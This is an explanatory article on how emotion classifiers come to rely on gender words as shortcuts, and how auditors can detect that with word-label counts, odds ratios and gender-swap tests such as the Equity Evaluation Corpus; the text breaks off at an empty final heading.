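# Gender Words as Shortcuts in Emotion Classifiers: Finding Them with Attribution Maps and Removing Them

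## What it means for an emotion classifier to rely on gender words

An emotion classifier is a model that assigns a text one or more emotion labels or scores the intensity of an emotion. Businesses use these models on reviews and customer messages, and public-health researchers use them on social media posts to study loneliness, stress or depression. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists these uses along with more contested ones in policing and intelligence. To train a classifier, developers label a collection of texts with emotions, and an algorithm adjusts the model to match those labels as often as possible. Any word or phrase that improves the match can gain weight in the model, even if it has nothing to do with emotion, such as "she", "my husband" or a first name. A classifier relies on gender words if changing only those words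 in a sentence changes its prediction, for example from sadness when the sentence is about a woman to anger when it is about a man.

### Inputs, outputs and labels

Given the sentence "My husband forgot to pick me up again" and the labels anger, fear, joy and sadness, an emotion classifier outputs a number for each label, say 0.60 for anger, 0.30 for sadness and 0.05 each for fear and joy. A system that gives a single answer picks the label with the highest number, while one that allows mixed emotions keeps every label above a threshold.

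Label sets can be much larger than this. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents about 58,000 Reddit comments labeled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. For example, "Guilty of doing this tbph" is labeled remorse. Having so many categories makes the task hard. The paper's model reached an average F1 score of 0.46, where 1 would mean that it found every instance of every emotion with no false alarms. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports 0.55 for a newer model tuned on the same data. These scores suggest that models are uncertain about many comments. When the emotional words don't settle the label, a weak cue elsewhere in the sentence can more easily change the prediction.

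Some training labels come from the writers themselves. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with their mood. Other labels come from outside annotators. For GoEmotions, three to five raters read each comment without any information about its author and marked the emotions they thought the writer was expressing. At least two raters agreed on some label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. The easiest method is to use hashtags or search terms, for example by collecting tweets that contain "#angry" and treating the hashtag as the label.

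These labels measure different things. A mood tag is a person's own account of a feeling, while a rater's label is a stranger's reading of the words. Mohammad distinguishes between the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion a reader perceives, and the emotions of people mentioned in the text. He adds that many systems detect only how emotional the language is, whatever their stated goal. In the example above, the writer may be furious and the husband only absent-minded, but the label "anger" doesn't specify whose anger it is.

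### Shortcuts, gender cues and proxy cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grassland but miss a cow on a beach, because grass predicted the label "cow" almost as well as the animal itself did in the training pictures.

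One of their toy experiments shows why ordinary testing misses the fault. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes swapped places. Shape and location had predicted the answer equally well in training, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the feature the network was meant to learn.

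In an emotion classifier, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the emotion the label names. Suppose 70% of the training sentences containing "she" are labeled sadness. Developers usually hold back a random part of the same data for testing, so about 70% of the test sentences with "she" will also have that label, and relying on the pronoun will raise a model's test score.

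A gender cue is a word that signals the gender of a person in the text. Pronouns, kinship terms and first names are the obvious kinds, and the word list of Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, also has job titles such as "policeman" and "actress". A proxy cue is a word that is not about gender but occurs more often with one gender, and so can stand in for a gender cue. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, looked for words of this sort in Wikipedia biographies. For verbs, adjectives and adverbs that appeared more than 500 times, they computed

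P(word | gender) / P(word),

which is the word's frequency in biographies of one gender relative to its frequency overall. "Cooking", "danced" and "kisses" came out near the top for women, "presiding", "oversee" and "pledged" for men. The women's list also has "emotionally" and "happily" on it. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to strip out proxy cues wholesale, since "happily" leans towards women in these biographies and is also perfectly good evidence of joy.

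Deleting gender words may not stop a classifier from relying on gender if other words act as proxies for it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favored men. Deleting applicants' names did not help, because the model could still infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

An auditor can see which words a model relied on by computing an attribution map, which scores each word by how much it contributed to a given output. Jeyaraj and Delany, whose model detects gender stereotypes rather than emotions, found that "she", "liked" and "bake" had the highest scores in a sentence about a woman who liked to bake.

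### Subject's gender and writer's gender

The gender of the person a text describes (the subject's gender) is separate from the gender of the person who wrote it (the writer's gender). Dinan and colleagues make the same distinction and also treat the gender of the person addressed separately. In "My husband forgot to pick me up again," the words "my husband" identify the subject as a man and make it likely, though not certain, that the writer is a woman.

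A classifier can treat sentences about men and women differently and still be equally accurate for male and female writers. Suppose it outputs sadness for "She slammed the door and left" and anger for the same sentence with "he", so its prediction depends on the subject's gender. If men and women write sentences like this about women equally often, the mistakes affect both groups of writers equally, and comparing error rates by the writer's gender would not reveal the problem.

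The post "whatever, I'm fine, been up since four" has no gender cue, so a pronoun can't cause the classifier to mislabel it. But if more men than women express distress this way, and the classifier labels such posts "neutral", it will miss men's distress more often. Smirnov and colleagues found higher error rates on men's posts even with no gender information in the input, though they leave the cause open. An auditor can test whether the subject's gender affects the output by changing the gender words and checking whether the output changes. To test the effect of the writer's gender, the auditor instead needs texts whose writers have stated their gender.

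### Whether gender may count as evidence

Much of the research assumes that it is always wrong for a classifier's output to change when a gender word changes. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) compared scores across 8,640 English sentences written for the purpose and counted it as bias when a system consistently scored one gender or race higher. Several of the 219 systems they examined did so, by small margins. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model unbiased if it predicts each emotion equally often for men and women. They argue that an even split is the clearest baseline available because no objective record exists of how emotions divide by gender. They present this baseline as a way of measuring, not a claim about how people express emotion,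 so someone must still show that a departure from it is an error.

On the other side stands evidence that emotional expression does vary with gender. *Sensing Emotion in Voices*, a validation study of recorded vocal sounds, cites general support for the view that women are more expressive than men, with social norms as part of the explanation. Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou (2022), in *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task*, found that emotion classifiers often did better after training on female data than on male data, and that the two sets of models showed opposite trends on some emotions. If the same words go with sadness more often when a woman writes them, then

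P(sadness | words, woman) > P(sadness | words, man),

and a model built to make as few errors as possible will use the difference. Forbidding it to do so costs some accuracy.

This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The evidence on expressiveness concerns people who express their own feelings, so it bears on the writer's gender. It gives much less support for raising the sadness score when a writer refers to someone else as "she".

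Relying on gender words can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that in some type of ambiguous message, 55 of every 100 women are sad and 45 are angry, and that the figures are reversed for men. A model that has to pick one label is most accurate if it answers "sadness" for every woman and "anger" for every man. It is then right 55% of the time instead of 50%, but it mislabels all 45 angry women and turns a ten-point gap between the groups into a hundred-point gap.

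Real models show a similar exaggeration. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) used ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described events that had made them feel one of seven emotions. The researchers instructed five large language models to answer as a man or as a woman and to name the main emotion they would feel in each event. The models gave anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. Respondents' own reports did not support this pattern. Answering as a man, Llama2-13b identified 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were right; answering as a woman, it identified 49% of them. For one event, a serious argument with someone dear to her, a woman had reported anger, but a smaller Llama2 model answering as a woman gave sadness. The gender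 in these tests came from an instruction rather than a word in the text, so the results show that the models associate gender with emotion, but not that a classifier would rely on a word such as "she". Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues grant that men and women may experience the same event differently, but object that the models severely amplify the difference.

Much of the disagreement is about what the label should mean. If the aim is to predict how a typical rater would label a sentence, and raters see anger more readily in men, then "he" is evidence for the label "anger" and will keep predicting it on new text labeled by similar raters. The same word is a shortcut if the aim is to recover what the person in the sentence felt. Measuring accuracy cannot settle which aim to choose.

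Some gender words also carry information relevant to the emotion. In "My husband died", "husband" conveys how close the relationship was, as "wife" would but "neighbour" would not. In "A man followed her to her car", gender is arguably part of the threat, so a model whose fear score drops when the two genders are swapped may be responding to a real difference between the situations. ISEAR includes an event of this kind, in which a respondent recalled being insulted by a man. Where gender plays no such part in the event, equal predictions for male and female subjects seem like the right default, and anyone who defends a difference should have to justify it.

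### What human readers bring to the label

Raters also have expectations about gender. In *Sex Differences*, which researchers often cite for this, Condry and Condry (1976) had 204 men and women rate one infant's emotional responses to four stimuli, including a teddy bear and a jack-in-the-box. Half the raters heard that the infant was a boy and half that it was a girl. According to Herbert and colleagues, people tended to describe the same reaction as anger in the "boy" and as fear in the "girl". The ratings also depended on the rater's own sex and experience with young children.

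The finding has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sex Differences* entry, in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts, but two are the same 2010 paper. Participants in that paper did not rate the infant differently according to the label, and a 2019 study did not find the anger and fear pattern either. *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?* (Araujo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with an animated baby in which the name alone had a different effect. Women saw more pleasure in the baby when it had a girl's name than when it had no name. For adults, *Not Only Top-Down*, a study of face perception, reports that viewers tend to link male faces with anger and female faces with fear. So the stereotype probably exists, but the infant study is weak evidence for it.

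None of these experiments used text, but they give a reason to ask whether gender cues shift raters' labels. The GoEmotions procedure does not rule this out. Demszky and colleagues replaced people's names in the comments with a placeholder, but the raters had read the originals. A name could therefore have influenced a label even though it is missing from the published text used to train models.

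### Where the error would matter

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort support messages by anger and answers the angriest first. Two customers report the same fault on a relative's account. One writes "he has called four times and nobody rings back", and the other writes "she has called four times and nobody rings back". If the classifier treats "she" as a sign of sadness, it puts the second message further down the queue. Each output looks reasonable by itself, so staff would have little reason to suspect a problem.

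Missing an emotion does more harm in mental-health screening. A service might run a classifier over posts or case notes to choose whom a counsellor should contact, and a note that reads "he has stopped eating and won't see his friends" could score lower for sadness because of the word "he". Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, studied the related task of recognising depression. They found that gender associations in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that many classifiers build on, carried over into the system's results. The writer's gender also poses a risk. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a tool that under-detects men's emotions may miss men in distress when someone could still have helped.

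## How gender words become predictive in training data

A classifier that links "she" to sadness learned that link in training. The link may come from how developers collect texts, the topics those texts cover, the raters who label them, or the pretrained language model that developers fine-tune (train further on labeled examples) to make the classifier. Researchers have shown that topics correlate with labels in emotion datasets and that pretrained models associate gender with emotion. But they have mostly inferred the link between a particular gender word and an emotion label in a particular training set.

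### Collection and topics

A random sample of ordinary text would contain few examples of most emotions, so developers usually search for keywords or hashtags, pick forums where people complain or confide, or ask volunteers to describe a time when they felt a given emotion. Each method favours some texts over others. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model the result with a simple filter. Imagine a pool of texts in which "she" goes equally often with sadness and with anger. A collector draws texts one at a time and, whenever a text combines "she" with anger, throws it back with probability r and draws again. In the finished dataset,

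P(sadness | "she") = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the share is one half. If the collector discards half of the angry "she" texts, it rises to two thirds. Nobody collects data this way on purpose, and Gardner and colleagues offer the filter only as an approximation of biased collection. But it does explain why more data from the same source would not remove the bias, because the share would still settle at 1 / (2 − r).

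A search term can act as such a filter. *SOLO* (2020), a study of tweets about being alone, inferred writers' gender from their first names. Men had written 55% of the general tweets, but women had written 56% of the "lonely" tweets. If a developer used the "lonely" tweets as examples of sadness and the general ones as the contrast, the sadness examples would contain more women's writing. They would probably also contain more mentions of husbands and boyfriends, though this is a guess because the study counted writers, not gender words. Developers do train on such data. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention a corpus of tweets with emotion-related query terms among the resources used by the systems they compared.

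Topics can have the same effect. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, automatically sorted the texts of six datasets into topics and measured how strongly each topic was associated with each label. In ISEAR, the survey of emotional events, death was associated with sadness, alcohol with disgust, accidents with fear and exams with joy. They had expected such associations because people asked to recall an event for a given emotion tend to recall an important one. They then trained classifiers with one topic left out. On ISEAR, the average F1 score was 0.68 for topics included in training and 0.59 for the omitted topic. In four other emotion datasets, the gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.05.

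A classifier trained without the texts about death labeled a sentence about a close friend's unexpected death as joy. Wegge and Klinger suspect the word "friends", which belonged to the topic of love and so went with joy. A gender cue could become predictive in the same way. In another of their examples, someone organised an aunt's funeral, and a model may predict sadness although pride fits better. If people who write about funerals often mention aunts and grandmothers, "aunt" will also predict sadness. Wegge and Klinger did not count such words, so their evidence shows that this happens with topics but only makes it plausible for gender cues.

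### Raters

Raters who see sadness more readily in women would label texts in a way that links female words to sadness. The stereotype would have to be strong to create this link alone. If 300 texts contain "she", and half are sad and half angry, raters would have to mislabel 50 of the 150 angry texts as sad, or one in three, to produce 200 sadness labels and 100 anger labels. A weaker stereotype could still add to a link that data collection had already created.

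Hiring more raters would help only partly. Gardner and colleagues point out that a larger pool averages out individual quirks but not shared biases, and gender stereotypes are among the most widely shared. The 82 people who labeled GoEmotions were all native English speakers from India, and Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that this background probably affects the labels.

A direct test of whether gender words affect raters' labels would give two groups of raters the same sentences with the gender words swapped and compare their labels. Such evidence seems to be missing for emotion in text. Ordinary evaluation would not expose such a bias, because a model that repeats the raters' mistake is marked correct. Smirnov and colleagues warn that if annotators mislabel systematically, benchmarks built on their labels can overstate accuracy and hide the bias.

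### The pretrained model

Most current emotion classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large body of general text, so the model can associate gender with emotion before it is trained on any labeled examples. The best evidence comes from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who found stereotypes in the same direction, but of varying strength, in all five models they tested. Llama2-70b gave anger 3,270 times when answering as a man and 645 times when answering as a woman. Mistral-7b's answers differed least by gender.

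It is less clear where the models learned the association. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023) counted how often emotion words share a sentence with gendered words in four pretraining corpora. They conclude that negative emotions are associated mostly with non-binary terms and then with female ones. Their figures for men and women are more mixed. In Wikipedia, sadness accounted for 34% of the pairings with male terms and 31% of those with female terms, the reverse of the stereotype. In BookCorpus, a collection of books, both figures were about 20%.

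The association between gender and emotion also varies with the age and type of the text. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) compares word embeddings from 19th-century fiction with embeddings from *The Guardian*. In the fiction, emotion terms were closer to "women" than to "men", with average similarities of 0.101 and 0.056. In the newspaper, they were slightly closer to "men" (0.089) than to "women" (0.078). An auditor therefore can't assume that every pretrained model has learned the same association, or learned it from sentences as simple as "she was sad".

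### Auditing the labeled data

The labeled data is the easier part to check, because the auditor can count gender cues from a list. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used ten pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son", plus first names. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023), a study of sentiment models, used 685 terms, but 404 of them occurred fewer than ten times in its data and 221 never occurred. Pronouns were more frequent than most other terms. Some entries are also debatable, because "guy" has no neat female equivalent and hardly anyone uses the male counterpart of "feminism".

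For each cue, the auditor counts how many texts under each label contain it. Suppose a dataset has 500 sadness texts and 500 anger texts, with these counts for "she":

| | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "she" | 200 | 100 |
| Does not contain "she" | 300 | 400 |

The odds of finding "she" are 200 to 300 in a sadness text and 100 to 400 in an anger text. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio,

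(200 × 400) / (100 × 300) = 2.67,

where 1 would mean no association. Of the 300 texts with "she", 200 have the label sadness, so P(sadness | "she") is 0.67. To judge whether chance could produce such a share, Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. With p̂ = 0.67, p₀ = 0.5 and n = 300, z is about 5.8, so the observed share is almost six standard errors above one half. If "he" has the reverse counts, with 100 sadness texts and 200 anger texts, its odds ratio is 0.375 and its z for anger is also about 5.8.

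Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels. That works for balanced data, but in GoEmotions admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief, so an equal p₀ would make nearly every common word look like a sign of admiration. Setting p₀ to the label's share of the dataset, as *CKBP v2* (2023) does for a collection of commonsense statements, fixes this. Where a text can have several emotions, the auditor builds a separate table for each one, comparing texts that have the label with texts that lack it.

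Testing many words produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 cues against both labels at the 1% level should expect about two false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to 3.9. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words, which gave a threshold of about 5. "She" would also pass that threshold.

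The corrected test can miss predictive words that are rare. A kinship term that occurs 12 times, always in sadness texts, has a z of only 3.5, below the threshold of 3.9, so it makes sense to pool such terms and test them together. The test can also flag very common words for differences too small to matter. A pronoun in 30,000 texts passes the threshold when just 51.2% of those texts have the label. Checking the odds ratio as well guards against this mistake.

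*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) proposes candidate cues automatically. It requires a minimum odds ratio as well as statistical significance, then repeats the test on held-out data. It uses Fisher's exact test, which remains valid for small counts, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the proportion of false alarms among the flagged words and so misses fewer real associations than the Bonferroni correction.

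No statistic of this kind separates a shortcut from evidence, since "furious" would get a far higher z for anger than "he" does. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even "amazing" in a positive film review, because a competent reader would also look at the context. That is a reasonable standard for testing whether a machine understands language, but they grant that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately benefits from using the word. For an emotion classifier, someone still has to decide which of the flagged words are about feeling.

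### Counts in real emotion datasets

No table of gender words by label seems to exist in print for GoEmotions, ISEAR or SemEval-2018 Affect in Tweets, three obvious places to look. The nearest thing is a count by Kadan and colleagues on the SemEval data. They searched its roughly 10,000 texts for 735 emotion words and for lists of about 200 male and 200 female terms, and recorded which emotions appeared alongside each gender:

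| Emotion words | With female terms | With male terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Fear | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Joy | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Sadness | 19.1% | 17.8% |

Kadan and colleagues interpret this as an imbalance, with the three negative emotions more common for women and joy more common for men. But the gaps are small, and the stereotype of angry men and sad women does not appear. The ratio of sadness to anger for female terms is 0.98 times the ratio for male terms, where 1 would mean no association. The count is also of emotion words rather than labels, so "she is not happy" would count towards joy.

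For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues list up to five words most strongly associated with each emotion. None is a gender cue. The words are the expected ones, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "died" for grief. Gender cues may well appear further down the ranking, and readers can check this with the script that Demszky and colleagues released. They can't check first names this way, because the published text replaces them with a placeholder.

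ISEAR records the gender of its respondents, and women supplied about 55% of the events. The survey asked respondents to describe events for all seven emotions, so the share written by women should be roughly the same for each label. The gender of the people in the stories could still vary by emotion, and the respondents' gender doesn't show whether it does.

### A toy classifier

A naive Bayes classifier shows what a cue like "she" can do to a prediction. This simple model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and converts the sum into a probability. (Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a baseline that likewise worked from single words.) A word's weight is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in sadness texts than in anger texts. "She" occurs in 40% of the sadness texts and 20% of the anger texts, so its weight is

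log(0.40 / 0.20) = log 2 = +0.69.

For "he", the two percentages are reversed and the weight is −0.69. These weights are smaller in magnitude than the logarithm of the odds ratio, 0.98, because the model doesn't use absent words as evidence.

Now give "upset" a weight of +0.20, which makes it slightly more typical of sadness, and "furious" a weight of −3, which makes it about 20 times as common in anger texts. "Was" gets zero. The two labels are equally frequent, so there is no other term to add, and a text whose weights sum to s has

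P(sadness) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| Sentence | Sum of weights | P(sadness) |
|---|---|---|
| She was upset | +0.89 | 0.71 |
| He was upset | −0.49 | 0.38 |
| She was furious | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| He was furious | −3.69 | 0.02 |

Replacing "she" with "he" lowers the sum by 1.39 in both pairs. In the pair with "upset", where the emotion is ambiguous, this changes the prediction from sadness to anger. In the pair with "furious", the prediction is anger either way and the probability changes by only 0.07, so the shortcut is hard to detect in texts where the emotion is clear.

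The gender shortcut has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that one test text in ten contains one of the two pronouns and no other evidence of the emotion, while the rest are clear. The model gets 67% of the ambiguous texts right by following the pronoun, against 50% by guessing, which adds less than two percentage points to its overall accuracy. On new texts where the pronouns predict nothing, the model loses that gain, but the drop could easily be mistaken for noise.

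### Why training keeps the cue

Training adjusts a neural classifier's weights to lower a loss, rather than setting them by counting. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for each text is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model has no other evidence and predicts 0.5 for each of the 300 texts with "she", the average loss on them is 0.693. If it predicts sadness with probability 0.67, the average falls about 8%, to 0.637. The loss has no term for whether a word is evidence of feeling, so nothing in it offsets this reduction.

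In a linear model trained this way, the weight of "she" stops changing only when the predicted probabilities of sadness, summed over all texts with "she", equal the number of those texts labeled as sadness. In the example, the sum is 150 at a weight of zero, but 200 of the texts are labeled as sadness, so training increases the weight. If no text contains both pronouns and the model has no other words to use, the weight settles at +0.69, the same value as the naive Bayes weight computed from the counts.

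Gardner and colleagues give another reason why a model may learn a crude rule when a better one exists. Changing one word in a text can change its correct label, but a dataset rarely contains two texts that differ by just one word. A rule that misses such distinctions can therefore fit the training data well, and a learning algorithm biased towards simple rules may learn it.

### Why a correlation does not prove use

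The stopping condition also shows when training will leave a gender word alone. If other words already account for the extra sadness among the "she" texts, the predictions add up to 200 without any help from the pronoun, and its weight can stay at zero. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 texts are about break-ups, and that "she" appears in 60% of those and 10% of the rest, whatever the label:

| | Sadness texts | with "she" | Anger texts | with "she" |
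|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ups | 300 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| Other topics | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 500 | 100 |

The totals, the overall odds ratio of 2.67 and the z of 5.8 are the same as before, but within each topic the odds ratio is exactly 1. Naive Bayes, which weighs every word separately, would still give "she" a weight of +0.69. For a linear model that can recognise break-ups from other words, the pronoun adds no predictive information. An auditor should therefore repeat the table within topics where the data allows it. The raw GoEmotions files record the forum each comment came from, which helps with this.

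Trained models differ in which predictive cues they use. Ravuru and Srivastava studied inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In their training data, the word "never" had an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction", close to the figure for "she" above. Of ten cues that passed their statistical tests, a BERT model used nine and a RoBERTa model used six, although both were trained on the same data. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction cues that BERT used. On sentiment, the closest of their tasks to emotion, they found no cue that the model used.

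Gardner and colleagues tested this more directly by giving trained inference models a single word as the whole input. On a large dataset, the words most strongly associated with a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. On a much smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence. Neither group tested an emotion classifier.

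A classifier can also rely on "she" and "he" even when the fine-tuning dataset has equal counts of both, if the association came with the pretrained model and fine-tuning left it in place. Herbert and colleagues raise this possibility for models they fine-tuned on 200 captions about only one gender, suggesting that the underlying bias may be hard to shift with so few examples.

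## Swapping gender words to see whether predictions move

A swap test compares a model's outputs on two texts that differ only in their gender cues, such as "She slammed the door" and "He slammed the door". The difference between the two outputs is the swap gap. If the model always gives the same output for the same text, any gap must come from the swapped words. The test doesn't require training data or correct labels, because it only compares the model's outputs with each other.

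### Building the pairs

The auditor can write templates or use real sentences. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "(person) feels (emotion word)", and filling the slots from a few word lists gives hundreds of pairs. Real sentences are closer to the text the model will process, but they are harder to swap. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I took her car", so a plain find-and-replace produces bad grammar, and the model may react to that instead of the gender.

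Sentences about two people require a choice between swapping one person's gender and swapping both. Turning "She shouted at her husband" into "He shouted at his husband" changes the gender of the person shouting, but it also makes the couple same-sex. "He shouted at his wife" keeps the couple opposite-sex, but it changes both people's genders and describes an event that many readers would find more threatening.

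Fixed rules are safer than a language model for swapping gender words. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that reverses the genders in classic novels, relies mainly on rules because language models sometimes changed characters' names inconsistently or missed gendered words.

The auditor should also exclude texts in which the swap makes no sense or changes the evidence. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, excludes pregnancy and prostate complaints for this reason. In emotion data, the same rule would exclude "I gave birth last night" and, arguably, "A man followed her to her car".

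A third, gender-neutral version helps show which word moves the score. Suppose a model's sadness score is 0.62 for "She slammed the door", 0.48 for "He slammed the door" and 0.50 for "They slammed the door". Most of the gap seems to come from "she". But the neutral word can have its own associations, and "they" may mean several people.

### Measuring the gap

For each pair, the auditor computes

d = score(female version) − score(male version)

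and averages the results. A paired t-test then checks whether chance could explain an average this far from zero:

t = d̄ / (s / √n).

Here d̄ is the mean gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps and n is the number of pairs. Using gaps instead of raw scores removes the large differences between sentences, such as between one containing "furious" and one containing "upset", which could hide a small effect of gender. With 100 pairs, a mean gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, t is 4, well above the value of about 2 needed at the 5% level.

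With 10,000 pairs, a mean gap of only 0.002 would give the same t, so the auditor should also report the mean gap, the mean absolute gap (which ignores the sign), and how often the swap changes the predicted label. If a model scores women 0.10 higher in half the pairs and 0.10 lower in the other half, the mean gap is zero even though every prediction depends on gender, while the mean absolute gap is 0.10.

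*Gender Bias in BERT* gives both figures for models of sentiment, a related task. Across 25,000 texts, swapping the full list of gender terms produced a mean gap of 0.0016 and a mean absolute gap of 0.0030 in one RoBERTa model. The effect was statistically significant but very small on average.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus for the founding study of this kind on emotion. The corpus has 8,640 sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with (person) was (emotion word)", and four have only a person slot, as in "I saw (person) in the market". The person slot takes either a word or phrase from one of ten pairs, such as "my mother" and "my father", or one of 40 first names. The emotion slot takes one of 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness.

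First names have no natural partners, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for the 20 female names with the average for the 20 male names. Each combination of template and emotion word therefore gives 11 comparisons, ten from the paired phrases and one from the names:

11 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 1,584.

They applied the test to 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition on emotion in tweets. Each system scored the intensity of one emotion, or of valence (how positive the feeling is), from 0 to 1. The teams ran their systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose, so they could not tune the systems to pass. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then ran a paired t-test on each system for gender and another for race, so they divided the 5% significance level by 438, the total number of tests.

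| Score | Systems | No consistent gap | Higher for women | Higher for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 |

Roughly 75% of the systems for each emotion, and 86% of those for valence, consistently scored one gender higher. The average gaps in these systems were at most 0.03. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report a largest gap of 0.34, although they mention in the appendix one very inaccurate system whose gaps covered the whole range from −1 to 1. A typical gap would rarely change a decision, but a few sentences would get very different scores. Most sentences in the corpus change only one gender cue at a time, and they point out that a longer text with several cues could show a bigger effect.

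Of the 34 anger systems with a consistent gap, 21 scored women higher, contrary to the stereotype of angry men. For fear, 23 of 35 scored men higher, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect with a stereotype that situations involving men are more frightening. That explanation fits templates where the person causes the fear, such as "(Person) made me feel scared", but not those where the person is afraid, such as "(Person) feels scared". A model could score fear higher for male causes and for frightened women, and pooling the templates would partly hide both effects, so it would be better to report each role separately.

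A system with no consistent gap could still be sensitive to gender. Among the anger systems in that group, the average gap was 0.042 in pairs where the female version scored higher and −0.043 in pairs where it scored lower. In the systems that consistently scored women higher, the figures were only 0.019 and −0.014. Swapping gender words therefore changed scores more in the systems with no consistent gap, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most systems without a consistent gap also did poorly on real tweets.

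The t-test also treats the 1,584 pairs as independent, even though they reuse the same 11 comparisons in 144 sentence frames. If a model's predictions for "my aunt" are unusual, that can affect 144 pairs. The results are therefore good evidence about these particular words but weaker evidence about gender words in general. A more cautious auditor would average the gaps for each comparison and then test the 11 averages.

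### Sentences without emotion words

Kiritchenko and Mohammad separately analysed the four templates that contain no emotion words. Only 29 of the 219 systems showed a significant gap on these sentences, but with just 44 pairs, the test can miss gaps that a larger set would detect. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean gap must be about 0.032 to pass the corrected test with 44 pairs, compared with about 0.005 with 1,584 pairs.

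The average gaps tended to be larger on these neutral sentences than on the whole corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that gender words have more influence when the sentence is neutral, as in the toy classifier, where the pronoun mattered most in ambiguous text. Their evidence is thin. Across all systems, the average gap in pairs where women scored higher rose from 0.023 to 0.026 for sadness and from 0.020 to 0.025 for valence, but stayed at 0.022 for fear. The increases are bigger among the systems with significant gaps, but only large gaps reach significance in a small sample, so that comparison exaggerates the difference. Testing ambiguous text, where a shortcut could do the most damage, requires far more than 44 pairs.

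### A baseline trained only on the tweets

Most of the 219 systems combined the labeled tweets with other resources, such as word embeddings, emotion dictionaries or pretrained models, so their gaps could have come from any of these. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore also examined their own baseline, a support vector machine (a standard classifier, here adapted to predict scores) that used only the individual words in the training tweets.

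The baseline's predictions still changed with the swaps. Its largest and smallest gaps differed by 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task. It tended to give the male versions higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and the female versions higher scores for valence. Because the model was trained only on the labeled tweets, Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that those tweets linked gender words to emotions.

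This is the most direct evidence that an emotion classifier can pick up gender cues from its labeled data, but it does not show how the data came to link gender with emotion. The organisers collected the tweets by searching for emotion words and then had people annotate them, so the link could come from the search terms, the topics or the raters. Some of it may also be chance, because a phrase such as "my aunt" may occur in very few training tweets. On sentences that differed in the race suggested by the names, the spread was below 0.002, perhaps because the tweets rarely contained those names.

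The baseline scored anger higher for men, but most anger systems with a consistent gap scored it higher for women. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that other resources and learning methods can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in the labeled data. An auditor who has counted gender words in the training set still has to test the finished model.

### Later versions and newer models

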